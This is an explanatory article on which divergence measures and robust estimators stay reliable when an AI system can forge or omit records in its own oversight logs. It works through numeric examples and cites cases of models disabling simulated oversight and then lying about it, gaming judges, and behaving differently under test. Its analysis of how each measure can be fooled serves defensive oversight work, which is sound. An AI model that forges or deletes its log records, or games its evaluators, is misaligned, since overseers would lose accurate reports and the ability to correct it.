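# Which divergence measures stay reliable when an AI system can corrupt the data used to oversee it

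## Overseeing an AI system with data it can influence

Developers learn what an AI system does mostly from records. For example, people mark the better of two chatbot answers, a test suite marks a program as passing or failing, and an agent working on a company's servers leaves a log of the commands it ran. Records like these are *oversight data* when people use them to train or judge an AI system. We call the system a *policy*, the term in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for a rule that gives a probability to each possible output or action.

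Using oversight data usually means comparing probability distributions, such as a model's predictions and what raters did, or this month's log and a trusted log. A *divergence* measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are equal. The choice of divergence starts to matter once some records are false, because a small share of false records can make one divergence infinite while barely changing another. False records can arise without an outside attacker, because the AI system under oversight produces much of the data.

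### How a policy gets into its own oversight data

Rated outputs are the simplest example of oversight data that an AI system can influence. The policy writes answers, a judge (a person or another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes how models in medical systems move toward whatever the judge rewards, including the judge's known weaknesses, such as a preference for longer answers, for agreement with the user, or for text from its own model family. The article cites a case in which appropriateness, measured on physicians' criteria held out from training, fell below that of the untrained model, though the case includes no data on whether patients were worse off. Choosing between prompts by judge score creates the same pressure even without training, because the winning prompt may simply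 be the one that best suits the judge's tastes.

Human judges may get worse as training continues. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that if a company counts approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. People would then check less, and the next round of approvals would carry less information. The paper does not measure whether this happens.

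An overseer often has nothing to check an AI system's written reports against. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) considers AI systems that summarise documents, review papers or translate text for an overseer who has no correct answer and may lack the expertise to produce one. Any score the overseer computes depends on text that the scored system wrote.

Logs have a similar weakness. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Much of that evidence comes from the system itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which models instructed to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and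 then made false statements about their actions when confronted. Models can also produce different outputs in tests than in real use, so even an accurate test log may not represent what happens later. The statistical problem is that some records do not come from the distribution the overseer assumes, whether or not AI systems have intentions.

### Three jobs for a divergence

Divergences are most commonly used to fit a model to data. Suppose a developer wants a model that predicts whether a human rater will approve an answer. The usual loss is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the rater did. Its average over the data equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence (defined below) between data and model, so lowering one lowers the other. If raters approve 70% of answers of a certain kind, the best-fitting prediction is 0.7. If somebody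 has forged some of the approvals, the best-fitting prediction is the approval rate with the forgeries included.

A divergence can also serve as an evaluation score or a test. An auditor might compare an agent's current log with one from a month when people checked every entry by hand, and ask how well any procedure could tell the two logs' entries apart. In Robertson and Koyejo's version, a model called a *critic* predicts whether two reports describe the same source document. The more accurate its predictions can be, the more information the reports share.

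Then there is the penalty on a policy. Here the developer starts from a *reference policy*, a trusted earlier model, and trains a new policy to maximise

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Say that flattery earns a chatbot higher ratings. If the reference policy rarely writes flattery, each move toward it adds to the penalty, and training settles where a further gain in ratings would cost more than it brings.

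False data enter these jobs at different points. When a developer fits a model, the false data are in the records that the model imitates. When an evaluator makes a comparison, either side may contain false data, and the evaluator has only a finite sample. With the penalty, the developer can get both sets of probabilities directly from the models, and the corruption enters through the reward. There is therefore no reason to expect one measure to be best for all three jobs.

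### Four measures, with numbers

Suppose a coding agent succeeds at half of its tasks, but its log records success in 90% of them. P is the true distribution, (0.5 pass, 0.5 fail), and Q is the logged one, (0.9 pass, 0.1 fail). Lowercase p and q are the probabilities of single outcomes. For continuous data, the sums below become integrals.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, is the average log ratio of the two probabilities:

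KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ p log(p/q).

With natural logarithms this gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511. Swapping P and Q gives a different value, KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368. KL therefore depends on the order of the two distributions, and it also has no upper limit. The thesis *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains both facts with dice. Let P now be a fair die and Q a die that shows only even numbers. A run of even rolls is evidence for Q but never proves it, and KL(Q ‖ P) is log 2. A single odd roll proves that the die is P, and KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite.

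*Total variation*, TV, is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |p − q|.

In the example, the total variation distance (TV) is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. This is the smallest share of entries that somebody would have to change to turn the honest log into the false one, which here means changing 40 in every 100 entries from fail to pass. TV also determines how well an auditor can tell P from Q after seeing one entry. If a fair coin decides whether the entry comes from P or from Q, the auditor's best possible guess is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), here 0.3.

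The *Hellinger distance*, H, compares square roots of probabilities:

H² = 1 − Σ √(pq), or 1 − ∫ √(pq) for densities.

The sum is √0.45 + √0.05 = 0.894, so H² is 0.106 and H is 0.325. (H² here runs from 0 to 1. Many texts leave out a factor of one half, so their H² runs from 0 to 2.) Because of the square roots, 1 − H² multiplies across independent entries, a rule that total variation lacks. Ten independent entries from the agent's log give 0.894¹⁰ = 0.328, so H² rises to 0.672.

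All three of these compare probability at the same outcome, as *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (2026) points out for KL and TV. The *Wasserstein distance*, W1, takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. Its origin is a problem of earth-moving: a builder has soil in some places, needs it in others, and pays for mass times distance. Formally,

W1(P, Q) = min over pairings of the average of d(x, y),

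where a pairing draws x from P and y from Q together, and d is the distance between them. With pass and fail one point apart, turning P into Q moves 0.4 of the mass by one point, so W1 is 0.4. If the score for a pass is 100 and for a fail 0, the same log gives W1 = 40. An equivalent definition will matter for critics: W1 is the largest gap between the two averages of any function that changes no faster than the distance does.

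W1 differs from the other three most clearly when the data shift slightly. If every rating in one dataset is 7.0 and every rating in another is 7.1, the two share no outcomes, so TV and H take their maximum of 1 and KL is infinite. W1 is 0.1. Someone has to judge whether 7.0 and 7.1 are nearly the same, and they express that judgement by choosing d.

| Measure | Range | Log with 10% failures | Log with no failures |
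|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P ‖ Q), honest to logged | 0 to ∞ | 0.511 | ∞ |
| KL(Q ‖ P), logged to honest | 0 to ∞ | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| TV | 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| H | 0 to 1 | 0.325 | 0.541 |
| W1, pass and fail one point apart | 0 to the largest distance | 0.4 | 0.5 |

### The family of f-divergences

KL, TV and H² are members of one family. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The corresponding *f-divergence* is

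D_f(P ‖ Q) = Σ q f(p/q),

the average under Q of f applied to the probability ratio. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, trace the idea to Ali and Silvey and to Csiszár. The choice f(t) = t log t gives KL, f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives TV, and f(t) = ½(1 − √t)² gives H² in the scaling used here. (The chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)², is another member.)

The formula needs an extra rule for outcomes with zero probability under Q, where p/q has no finite value. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) give this rule in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. Each such outcome adds its probability under P times the slope that f approaches for very large ratios. That slope is ½ for TV and H². For t log t it is infinite, which is why KL is infinite in the table for the log with no failures. The same slope helps explain later results about corrupted data.

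W1 doesn't belong to the family because it depends on the distances between outcomes, which can't be computed from p/q. W1 is at most TV times the largest distance between any two outcomes, and it equals TV when every two different outcomes are at distance 1.

### Inequalities between the measures

Hellinger distance and total variation control each other:

H² ≤ TV ≤ H √(2 − H²).

For a single log entry, this gives 0.106 ≤ 0.4 ≤ 0.447. It is more useful for the ten entries, where calculating TV directly takes more work but H² = 0.672 came from one multiplication. TV must lie between 0.672 and 0.945, so an auditor who sees ten entries and guesses as well as possible is wrong between 3% and 16% of the time, down from 30% with one entry.

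KL also controls TV, through *Pinsker's inequality*:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

Pinsker's inequality holds for either direction of KL. In the example, the two directions give bounds of 0.505 and 0.429, and the true TV is 0.4. Once KL passes 2, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, but the alternative TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)) stays below 1 for every finite KL. The name is a little unfair, since Sason and Verdú credit the proof to Csiszár and Kullback, and to Kemperman independently a bit later. They note that the work usually cited for the inequality contains only two bounds that combine into a much weaker one.

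No general inequality bounds KL from above in terms of TV or H, because two distributions can be arbitrarily close in TV while the KL between them is arbitrarily large. Such a bound does exist if the ratio p/q never exceeds some number V. With H scaled as it is here, Foster and Rakhlin's version is KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ 2(2 + log V) H². In the agent's log, V = 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the bound is 0.762, while the true KL is 0.511. An overseer can therefore infer a small KL from a small H only if they can rule out extreme ratios, and an adversary who writes some of the records may be able to create them.

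The last general fact is the *data-processing inequality*. If draws from P and Q go through the same procedure, no f-divergence between the two distributions can increase. The procedure may discard, merge, relabel or randomise draws, but it may not use any information about a draw's source beyond the draw itself. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) states that transforming the data "can only reduce the ability to distinguish" the two distributions. For example, suppose the log separates minor failures from severe ones. The honest shares are 50% passes, 45% minor failures and 5% severe failures, and the logged shares are 90%, 2% and 8%. TV between the two is 0.43. Merging the two kinds of failure lowers it to 0.40, because the merged log no longer shows the rise in severe failures.

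This property makes f-divergences attractive for scoring an AI system's reports. If a score measures shared information, the system cannot raise it by rewording a report without learning anything new about its subject. The property holds only when both distributions go through the same procedure. If an agent edits the current log but not the trusted one, the inequality does not apply, and the edits can move the divergence up or down. W1 lacks the property altogether, as the change from a one-point to a hundred-point scale showed.

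### A model of partly false data

To ask how a measure behaves under corruption, one needs a model of corruption. The standard one comes from a 1964 paper by the statistician Peter Huber on estimating the centre of a set of measurements. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls it the founding paper of the "stability theory of statistical procedures". Under *Huber contamination* the data come from the mixture

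(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the honest distribution and Q now stands for anything at all that an adversary picks. The number ε is the contamination fraction. For each record, chance decides: with probability 1 − ε it comes from P, otherwise from Q. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, give two everyday cases, an election poll in which some people hide their true opinion and a national vote count in which a few constituencies send in rigged results.

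P, Q and ε are usually all unknown. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) notes that ε can't even be estimated from the data if Q can be any distribution. Some of what looks like contamination could be an unusual feature of P.

In the coding agent example, let Q be a distribution that always returns "pass". Raising the logged pass rate from 50% to 90% requires 0.5(1 − ε) + ε = 0.9, so ε = 0.8. That is twice the 40% of entries that need to change, because the model overwrites entries at random and half of them were already passes. An adversary who could read the honest log first and overwrite only failures would need to overwrite just 40% of the entries. The model doesn't allow this stronger kind of corruption, which is called adaptive contamination.

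Shares as large as these would ruin almost any method, and the theory mostly concerns small ε, such as one record in a hundred or a thousand. A measure that barely changes when ε is small prevents a few forged records from deciding what an overseer concludes, but it also discounts a few unusual records that may be true. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's backups in one task out of a thousand, and otherwise behaves exactly like a harmless agent, produces an honest log within 0.001 of the harmless agent's log in total variation, so such a measure would barely distinguish the two.

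## How far a few corrupted records move each measure

Under Huber contamination, the overseer observes P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the distribution of honest records, Q is the distribution of forged records, and ε is the fraction forged. How far P_ε lies from P depends on the measure and, for some measures, on how far out the adversary puts the forged records. Suppose honest records, such as an agent's rescaled task times, follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adversary controls 5% of the records and draws them first from N(20,1), then from N(200,1).

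### The four formulas

Total variation is the easiest to work out. Subtracting P from P_ε leaves ε(Q − P), so the probability of every event changes by ε times the gap between Q and P:

TV(P_ε, P) = ε · TV(Q, P) ≤ ε.

The forged records' distribution, Q = N(20,1), barely overlaps the honest distribution, P = N(0,1), so TV(Q, P) is almost exactly 1. Because 5% of the records are forged, the total variation distance between the observed and honest data is about 0.05. Moving the forged records out to 200 barely changes this distance, because TV(Q, P) can't exceed 1.

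W1 follows the same rule. By its second definition it is a gap between two averages, which also depends only on ε(Q − P). So

W1(P_ε, P) = ε · W1(Q, P).

The second factor, the distance the forged records are moved, has no upper limit here. N(20,1) is N(0,1) shifted by 20, so W1 is 0.05 × 20 = 1. If the forged records are centered at 200 instead, W1 is 10. A bounded scale does limit W1. With ratings from 1 to 10, for example, forging 5% of the records can't push W1 above 0.05 × 9 = 0.45.

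For Hellinger distance, the useful fact is that mixing leaves most of the honest density in place. At every point p_ε is at least (1 − ε)p, so ∫ √(p·p_ε) is at least √(1 − ε), and

H²(P_ε, P) ≤ 1 − √(1 − ε) ≈ ε/2.

In the example, the bound on H² is 0.025 for any Q. *Une alternative robuste au maximum de vraisemblance* (2017) uses the looser chain H² ≤ TV ≤ ε, which is enough to show that the adversary's choice of Q hardly matters. *Rho-estimators revisited* (2016) makes the same point with a bound that follows from convexity. The distance H can reach roughly √(ε/2), so very light contamination can move it more than TV. One forged record in a thousand gives a TV of at most 0.001 but an H of up to 0.022.

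The same fact settles one direction of KL. The ratio p/p_ε never exceeds 1/(1 − ε), so

KL(P ‖ P_ε) ≤ −ln(1 − ε),

which is 0.051 here. In the other direction the ratio is p_ε/p, and nothing caps it. With the forged records at N(m,1) and m large, they contribute 0.05 × (ln 0.05 + m²/2), and the honest records contribute 0.95 × ln 0.95. The sum is 9.8 for m = 20 and 999.8 for m = 200.

| Quantity | Forged records at 20 | Forged records at 200 | Limit over all Q |
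|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.05 | 0.05 | ε |
| H² | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 − √(1 − ε) |
| KL(P ‖ P_ε), honest first | 0.051 | 0.051 | −ln(1 − ε) |
| KL(P_ε ‖ P), observed first | 9.8 | 999.8 | none |
| W1 | 1 | 10 | ε × largest distance |
| Mean fitted by maximum likelihood | 1 | 10 | none |
| Median | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.066 |

The limits for the f-divergences all come from one inequality. Let s be the slope that f approaches for very large ratios. A convex f never rises faster than s, and p_ε/p equals (1 − ε) + ε·q/p, so

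D_f(P_ε ‖ P) ≤ f(1 − ε) + ε·s.

The first term comes from thinning out the honest records, and the second comes from forged records that land where honest ones never do. For TV, each term is ε/2. For H², the two add up to 1 − √(1 − ε). For KL with the observed data first, s is infinite, so the bound is useless. With the honest data first, f(t) = −log t, whose slope approaches zero as t grows, so only the first term, −ln(1 − ε), remains.

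### Why maximum likelihood follows the outliers

Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. This minimises the log loss and therefore KL(data ‖ model). *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes language model training in these terms. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Outcomes with the Total Variation Distance* (2020) points out that conventional Bayesian inference minimises the same KL. The most common fitting methods therefore use the direction of KL that has no upper limit.

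When the developer fits N(θ,1) to the contaminated data, the best θ is (1 − ε) times the honest mean plus ε times the forged mean. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier (2019) work out this case in *MMD-Bayes*. In the example, the best θ is 0.05 × 20 = 1, and it rises to 10 when the forged records are at 200.

The fit moves because this lowers the average log loss over all records. Apart from a constant, the log loss of a record x is (x − θ)²/2. Moving θ from 0 to 1 raises the average loss from 0.5 to 1 for honest records and lowers it from 200.5 to 181 for forged ones. Weighted by the records' shares, the increase is 0.475 and the decrease is 0.975, so the overall average falls by 0.5. *Robustifying Likelihoods by Optimistically Re-weighting Data* (Dewaskar, Tosh and colleagues, 2023) explains that, in general, a model minimising this KL must place enough probability wherever the data are, including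 on outliers.

The median barely moves. It is 0.066 for both positions of the forged records, the point where 95% of the honest share below it equals half the data. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same example to show that data can be within ε of honest in TV while their mean is arbitrarily far off. This difference is usually summarized by the *breakdown point*, the share of corruption an estimate can tolerate before an adversary can move it arbitrarily far. It is one half for the median and zero for the mean. *Divergence-Minimization for Latent-Structure Models* (2025) gives "essentially zero" for fitting by KL, because a record to which the model assigns very low probability can have unlimited influence on the fit.

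Blaming KL alone seems too sweeping, because the choice of model also matters. For a normal model, the log loss is squared error. For a Laplace model, whose density falls off like e^(−|x − θ|), it is absolute error, and minimising absolute error gives the median. If P is Laplace, KL(P_ε ‖ P) still grows without limit as the corrupted records move farther away, but the fitted centre barely moves. Large shifts in the fit come from combining KL with a model whose tails are so thin that distant records become extremely improbable.

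Forged records can affect a maximum likelihood fit even when they lie well inside the range of the data. Dewaskar and colleagues simulated 1,000 records in two tight groups, centred at −2.5 and 2.5 with standard deviation 0.25, and replaced 5% with values spread evenly between −1 and 1. A record at 0 is ten standard deviations from the centre of either group, and the maximum likelihood fit was sensitive to the corrupted 5%.

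Text has the same problem. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, consider a model that reproduces the training text perfectly except for a share c, to which it gives probability zero. Its TV from the data is c and its KL is infinite. They also read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a set of news articles with their titles, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text the model had to summarise. The average log loss was 34.3 on those headlines and 20.5 on the rest, so the 35% produced 47% of the total loss. Training to lower the loss therefore strongly pushes a model to learn to invent facts.

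A developer can avoid this by minimising TV or Hellinger distance instead, as minimum distance estimators do, though the computation is harder.

### The direction that helps a detector

KL's sensitivity makes it awkward for fitting but can help catch an intruder. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) studies a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner knows the distribution P of legitimate users' behaviour and decides which events to reject, but it may reject at most a fraction δ of legitimate events. The adversary knows the learner's rule and picks the distribution Q of the intruder's behaviour. If Q can be anything, the learner can do no better than reject events at random, which misses a fraction 1 − δ of intrusions.

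The game is only interesting if the adversary's distribution Q must differ from the legitimate users' distribution P by some minimum amount. El-Yaniv and Nisenson call a requirement that KL(P ‖ Q) be large "vacuous". The adversary can make this divergence very large by almost never doing one thing that legitimate users do, and can otherwise attack as before. Requiring a large KL(Q ‖ P) does constrain the adversary, who can only meet it by doing things that legitimate users rarely do.

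For example, say legitimate agents read files in 90% of their actions, write in 9% and delete in 1%. An intruder that only reads has an infinite KL(P ‖ Q), but its KL(Q ‖ P) is ln(1/0.9) = 0.105. For its KL(Q ‖ P) to reach 1, at least 34% of its actions would have to be something other than reads.

TV barely separates the log of the agent that occasionally deletes a customer's backups from a harmless agent's log. If harmless agents never delete backups, KL with the suspect log first is infinite. W1 can also reflect the deletions, but the overseer has to decide how bad they are. For example, if the overseer places a deleted backup 10,000 units from an ordinary outcome, W1 is 10. Neither measure can distinguish a true record of a deletion from a forged one, and a single forged record would also make that KL infinite.

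### Records that disappear

So far we have assumed that the adversary only mixes in forged records. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) points out that Huber's model lets the adversary add to the honest distribution but not subtract from it, and that the set of all distributions within ε of the honest one in TV is strictly larger than the set Huber's model allows. An AI system that writes its own log could also leave records out, which is at least as worrying as adding forged ones.

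Suppose 5% of an agent's tasks end in severe failure and the observed log lists all of them as passes. TV is 0.05 and H² is 0.025, as in the first example, but the KL values are swapped. KL is now 0.051 with the observed log first and infinite with the honest log first. An adversary who instead replaces that 5% of records with a kind of entry that never occurs in the honest log makes both directions infinite. TV stays at 0.05, and H² rises to 0.05, its maximum here because it never exceeds TV. The limit on KL(P ‖ P_ε) in the table therefore holds only against an adversary who cannot remove any records.

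### Few large changes and many small ones

All of this corruption affects only 5% of the records, but data can also be slightly wrong in every record. *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (Chao and Dobriban, 2023) gives the example of hospitals with different imaging techniques, where every tissue image from one hospital differs slightly from what another would have produced. A similar case would be a chatbot whose confident tone adds a tenth of a point to every rating.

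X is an honest record, and X′ is the same record as the overseer sees it. If TV is at most ε, one can pair the records so that X and X′ differ with probability at most ε, but they may differ by any amount. If W1 is at most ε, one can pair them so that the average size of the difference is at most ε, but every record may have changed. Wang and colleagues call these partial and full contamination, and conclude that they need different measures.

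The mean can never move by more than W1. (In the table it moved by exactly W1, because the adversary moved all the forged records in the same direction.) Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, therefore call estimating a mean trivial under W1 corruption, though estimating variances or fitting a regression is not. For normal data and W2, a variant of the distance that averages squared differences, Chao and Dobriban prove that no method guarantees a smaller worst-case squared error than the plain average, however large the permitted shift. A few distant records can ruin the average, but the median has no advantage when every record moves a little, since adding 0.1 to every record moves both by 0.1.

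TV can react far too strongly to small changes, as it did to the ratings of 7.0 and 7.1. The more tightly the honest data cluster, the more strongly it reacts. In the table below, every record moves up by 0.1, and only the standard deviation of the honest data varies.

| Standard deviation | TV | H² | KL, either direction | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.383 | 0.118 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
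| 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 50 | 0.1 |

The shift barely changes the f-divergences when the data are spread out, but when the data are almost points, it makes them about as large as if someone had replaced the whole dataset. In the last two rows, an overseer who had allowed for 5% contamination in TV would have no guarantee, although every record is off by only 0.1.

A finite sample is always a set of points, which affects how total variation (TV) distance can be calculated from data. Zhu and colleagues note that the TV distance between a continuous distribution and a sample drawn from it does not shrink to zero, however large the sample grows. They substitute a weaker distance that compares only events in which a quantity exceeds a threshold.

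An overseer can't identify which kind of corruption has occurred from W1 alone. In the running example, W1 and the fitted mean are both 1 whether 5% of the records move by 20 or all of them move by 1. TV is 0.05 in the first case and 0.38 in the second, and the median moves by 0.066 in the first and by 1 in the second. An overseer with a trusted sample can therefore distinguish the two cases by computing more than one measure. Corruption of both kinds at once is harder to handle, which is one reason statisticians have built modified versions of W1 that disregard a small share of the data.

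## Fitting a model to corrupted data with likelihood, total variation or Hellinger distance

When an adversary places 5% of the records around 20, maximum likelihood puts the centre of the data at 1, although the honest centre is 0. A *minimum distance estimator* replaces KL with a distance that forged records can't inflate without limit. The developer chooses a family of models P_θ, here the normal distributions N(θ,1), and a distance D, and reports

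θ̂ = the value of θ for which D(P_ε, P_θ) is smallest,

where P_ε is again the observed mixture of honest and forged records. For the moment, assume the developer has so many records that they know P_ε exactly.

### A guarantee from the triangle inequality

Let P_θ be the honest distribution, and suppose the forgeries move the data by at most τ, so that D(P_ε, P_θ) ≤ τ. The estimator picks the closest model, so the fitted model P_θ̂ can't be farther from the data than P_θ is. If D obeys the triangle inequality, then

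D(P_θ̂, P_θ) ≤ D(P_θ̂, P_ε) + D(P_ε, P_θ) ≤ 2τ.

For TV, τ is at most ε, so the fitted model lies within 2ε of the honest one. The adversary could draw the forged records from any distribution at all, but P_θ̂ and P_θ both belong to the developer's family. What remains is a question about that family: how different can two parameters be when their distributions are within 2τ of each other? The answer is the *modulus of continuity*,

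m(2τ) = max |θ₁ − θ₂| over all pairs with D(P_θ₁, P_θ₂) ≤ 2τ,

and the estimator's error never exceeds it. As Zhu and colleagues note, the developer doesn't need to know ε to compute the fit, only to compute the guarantee. The argument fails for maximum likelihood, because KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality and KL(P_ε ‖ P_θ) has no upper limit anyway.

For two normal distributions whose means are Δ apart, with Φ the cumulative normal distribution,

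TV = 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1 and H² = 1 − exp(−Δ²/8).

At ε = 5%, the total variation distance between the fitted and honest models is at most 0.10, which limits Δ to 0.25. In Hellinger distance, forging can shift the data distribution by up to √(1 − √0.95) = 0.159. The distance between the fitted and honest models is then at most twice that, 0.318, which limits Δ to 0.92.

| Share forged | Bound on the error in the mean, TV | Bound on the error in the mean, Hellinger |
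|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.36 |

The difference comes from how far forging can move each distance, not from the normal family. For small Δ, both distances are roughly proportional to Δ (0.40Δ for TV and 0.35Δ for H). But forging moves TV by at most ε and H by up to about √(ε/2), so the bound on the mean is about 5ε under TV and about 4√ε under Hellinger. When 0.1% of the data is forged, the Hellinger bound is about 25 times larger.

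Another way to explain the loss is that the Hellinger bound also has to hold for changes that an adversary who controls 5% of the records can't make. For example, shifting every record by 0.45 stays within a Hellinger distance of 0.159, but the TV of that shift is 0.18. Chen and colleagues find the same loss in classical methods that guard against every distribution within a given Hellinger distance. Those methods give a squared error of order ε where ε² is achievable.

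### How close this comes to the best possible

No rule could do much better than the TV bound if the adversary can delete records as well as add them. For example, the TV distance between N(0,1) and N(0.25,1) is 0.10, and an equal mixture of the two is within 0.05 of each. The mixture could therefore result from corrupting 5% of either, so whatever mean the developer reports will be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of the two cases. The minimum distance estimator guarantees an error of at most 0.25, which is twice that lower bound.

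Donoho and Liu (1988), in *The "Automatic" Robustness of Minimum Distance Functionals*, proved that something like this holds in general. They compared the minimum distance estimator with all rules that return the right parameter when the data come exactly from the model, and measured contamination in the same distance that the estimator minimises. The estimator's sensitivity, the error an adversary can cause per unit of contamination when there is little of it, is at most twice the smallest possible among these rules. Its breakdown point, the amount of contamination at which an adversary can move the estimate arbitrarily far, is at least half the best possible. For Hellinger distance, the estimator's sensitivity is the smallest possible.

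One bad record can ruin the sample covariance matrix, so its breakdown point is 1/(n+1) for n records (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2017, *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*). A high breakdown point doesn't guarantee a small error. The median has the highest possible breakdown point, one half, but an adversary with 49% of the records can still move it by about two standard deviations. An error bound at a stated ε is more informative, and it implies that the estimate hasn't broken down at that ε.

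Donoho and Liu call this robustness "formal", because the departures from the model that occur in practice may not be within a small distance of it. For example, a guarantee about 5% contamination in TV doesn't cover the tightly clustered ratings that all rose by 0.1.

Under Huber contamination, where the adversary can only add records, the limit is lower. Chen and colleagues use the fact that two models can become indistinguishable once their TV is at most ε/(1 − ε). At 5% contamination, normal distributions with means 0.132 apart can be indistinguishable, so no rule can guarantee an error below 0.066, which is exactly the median's worst-case error. A developer worried only about the worst case can therefore use the median to estimate the centre of a one-dimensional normal distribution. Minimum distance estimation is useful mainly because it also works for models in which no single parameter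 is a median.

### Two attacks on the same data

The figure of 0.92 is a worst-case bound. The actual error under Huber contamination is smaller because the two steps of the bound can't both be tight at once. To move H by the full 0.159, the adversary must put forged records only where honest records never fall. Those records barely overlap any model with θ near 0, so they don't affect which of these models is closest, and the Hellinger estimate stays at 0.

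The table compares four estimates under two attacks. In the first, the adversary draws 5% of the records from N(20,1), as before. In the second, an agent omits the slowest 5% of its tasks from its log, which removes all records above 1.645.

| Estimate of the mean (honest value 0) | 5% forged around 20 | Highest 5% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.00 | −0.11 |
| Median | 0.07 | −0.06 |
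| Minimum TV | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Minimum Hellinger | 0.00 | −0.18 |

Minimum TV and minimum Hellinger fits both ignore the distant forgeries. But the Hellinger fit does worse than maximum likelihood when records disappear, which counts against it if the overseer's main worry is an AI system that omits its failures. Both Hellinger results come from the same feature of the distance, which the section on Hellinger fits below explains.

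### When the developer doesn't know the shape of the data

So far the developer has known that honest records follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Without any such knowledge, the developer can't guarantee anything about the mean, because a tiny share of extreme honest values could move it by any amount. Zhu and colleagues use a weaker but still sufficient assumption called *resilience*. A distribution is resilient if deleting any fraction η of its probability moves its mean by at most ρ.

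Their proof uses only deletions. Suppose P₁ and P₂ are both resilient and their TV is at most η. At each point, keep the lower of the two densities, then rescale so that the total is one. Call the result R. R can be obtained from either P₁ or P₂ by deleting at most a fraction η of it, so the mean of R is within ρ of both means, and the two means are within 2ρ of each other. This bounds the modulus of continuity. The minimum distance estimator picks the resilient distribution closest to the data and reports its mean.

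When the contamination ε is 5%, η is 2ε, or 10%. Deleting the top 10% of a normal distribution moves its mean by 0.195, so the error bound is 0.39, compared with 0.25 when the developer knows the distribution's exact shape. If the developer knows only that the variance is at most 1, deleting 10% can move the mean by 0.33, and the bound rises to 0.67. The error is of order √ε for distributions with bounded variance and of order ε√log(1/ε) for those with tails as thin as a normal distribution's.

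The assumption can exclude the cases an overseer cares about. If each backup deleted by the agent in the earlier example counts as 10,000 units of harm, the average is 10 units per task, and removing the records of those deletions, 0.1% of the total, lowers it to zero. An overseer who assumes that average harm is resilient, with ρ well below 10, therefore rules out this agent by assumption.

For tasks other than estimating a mean, Zhu and colleagues replace resilience with two conditions. The best fit to the full honest data must still do well after any small fraction of the data is deleted, and any fit that does well after such a deletion must also do well on the full data. In linear regression, both conditions hold if the inputs and the residuals have well-behaved fourth moments. With enough data, the excess squared error is then of order ε. A developer could use this result when predicting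 ratings from features of an answer, but only with a linear model.

### Total variation and finite samples

The developer doesn't know P_ε and has only a finite sample from it. The sample's empirical distribution has a TV distance of 1 from every normal distribution, so minimising TV can't favour one model over another.

The reason is the event "the record is one of these n points", which has probability 1 in the sample and zero under the model. The threshold-based distance that Zhu and colleagues use instead leaves such events out. They call it the *generalised Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*:

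max over f in a chosen set, and over thresholds t, of |P(f(X) ≥ t) − Q(f(X) ≥ t)|.

If the records are single numbers and f is the number itself, this is the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative curves. Restricting the events could weaken the guarantee, since distributions that differ greatly might agree on all the remaining events. This does not happen for two normal distributions with equal variance. The event that best separates them is "the record lies above the midpoint between their means", which is a threshold event, so the restricted distance equals TV.

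A large sample is also likely to be close to its source in this distance. With 10,000 single-number records, the gap is below 0.0136 with 95% probability. Adding this gap to ε raises the bound on the error in the mean from 0.25 to 0.32. With 1,000 records, the bound is 0.47. For n records of d numbers each, f can be any weighted sum of the d numbers, and the gap is then of order √(d/n).

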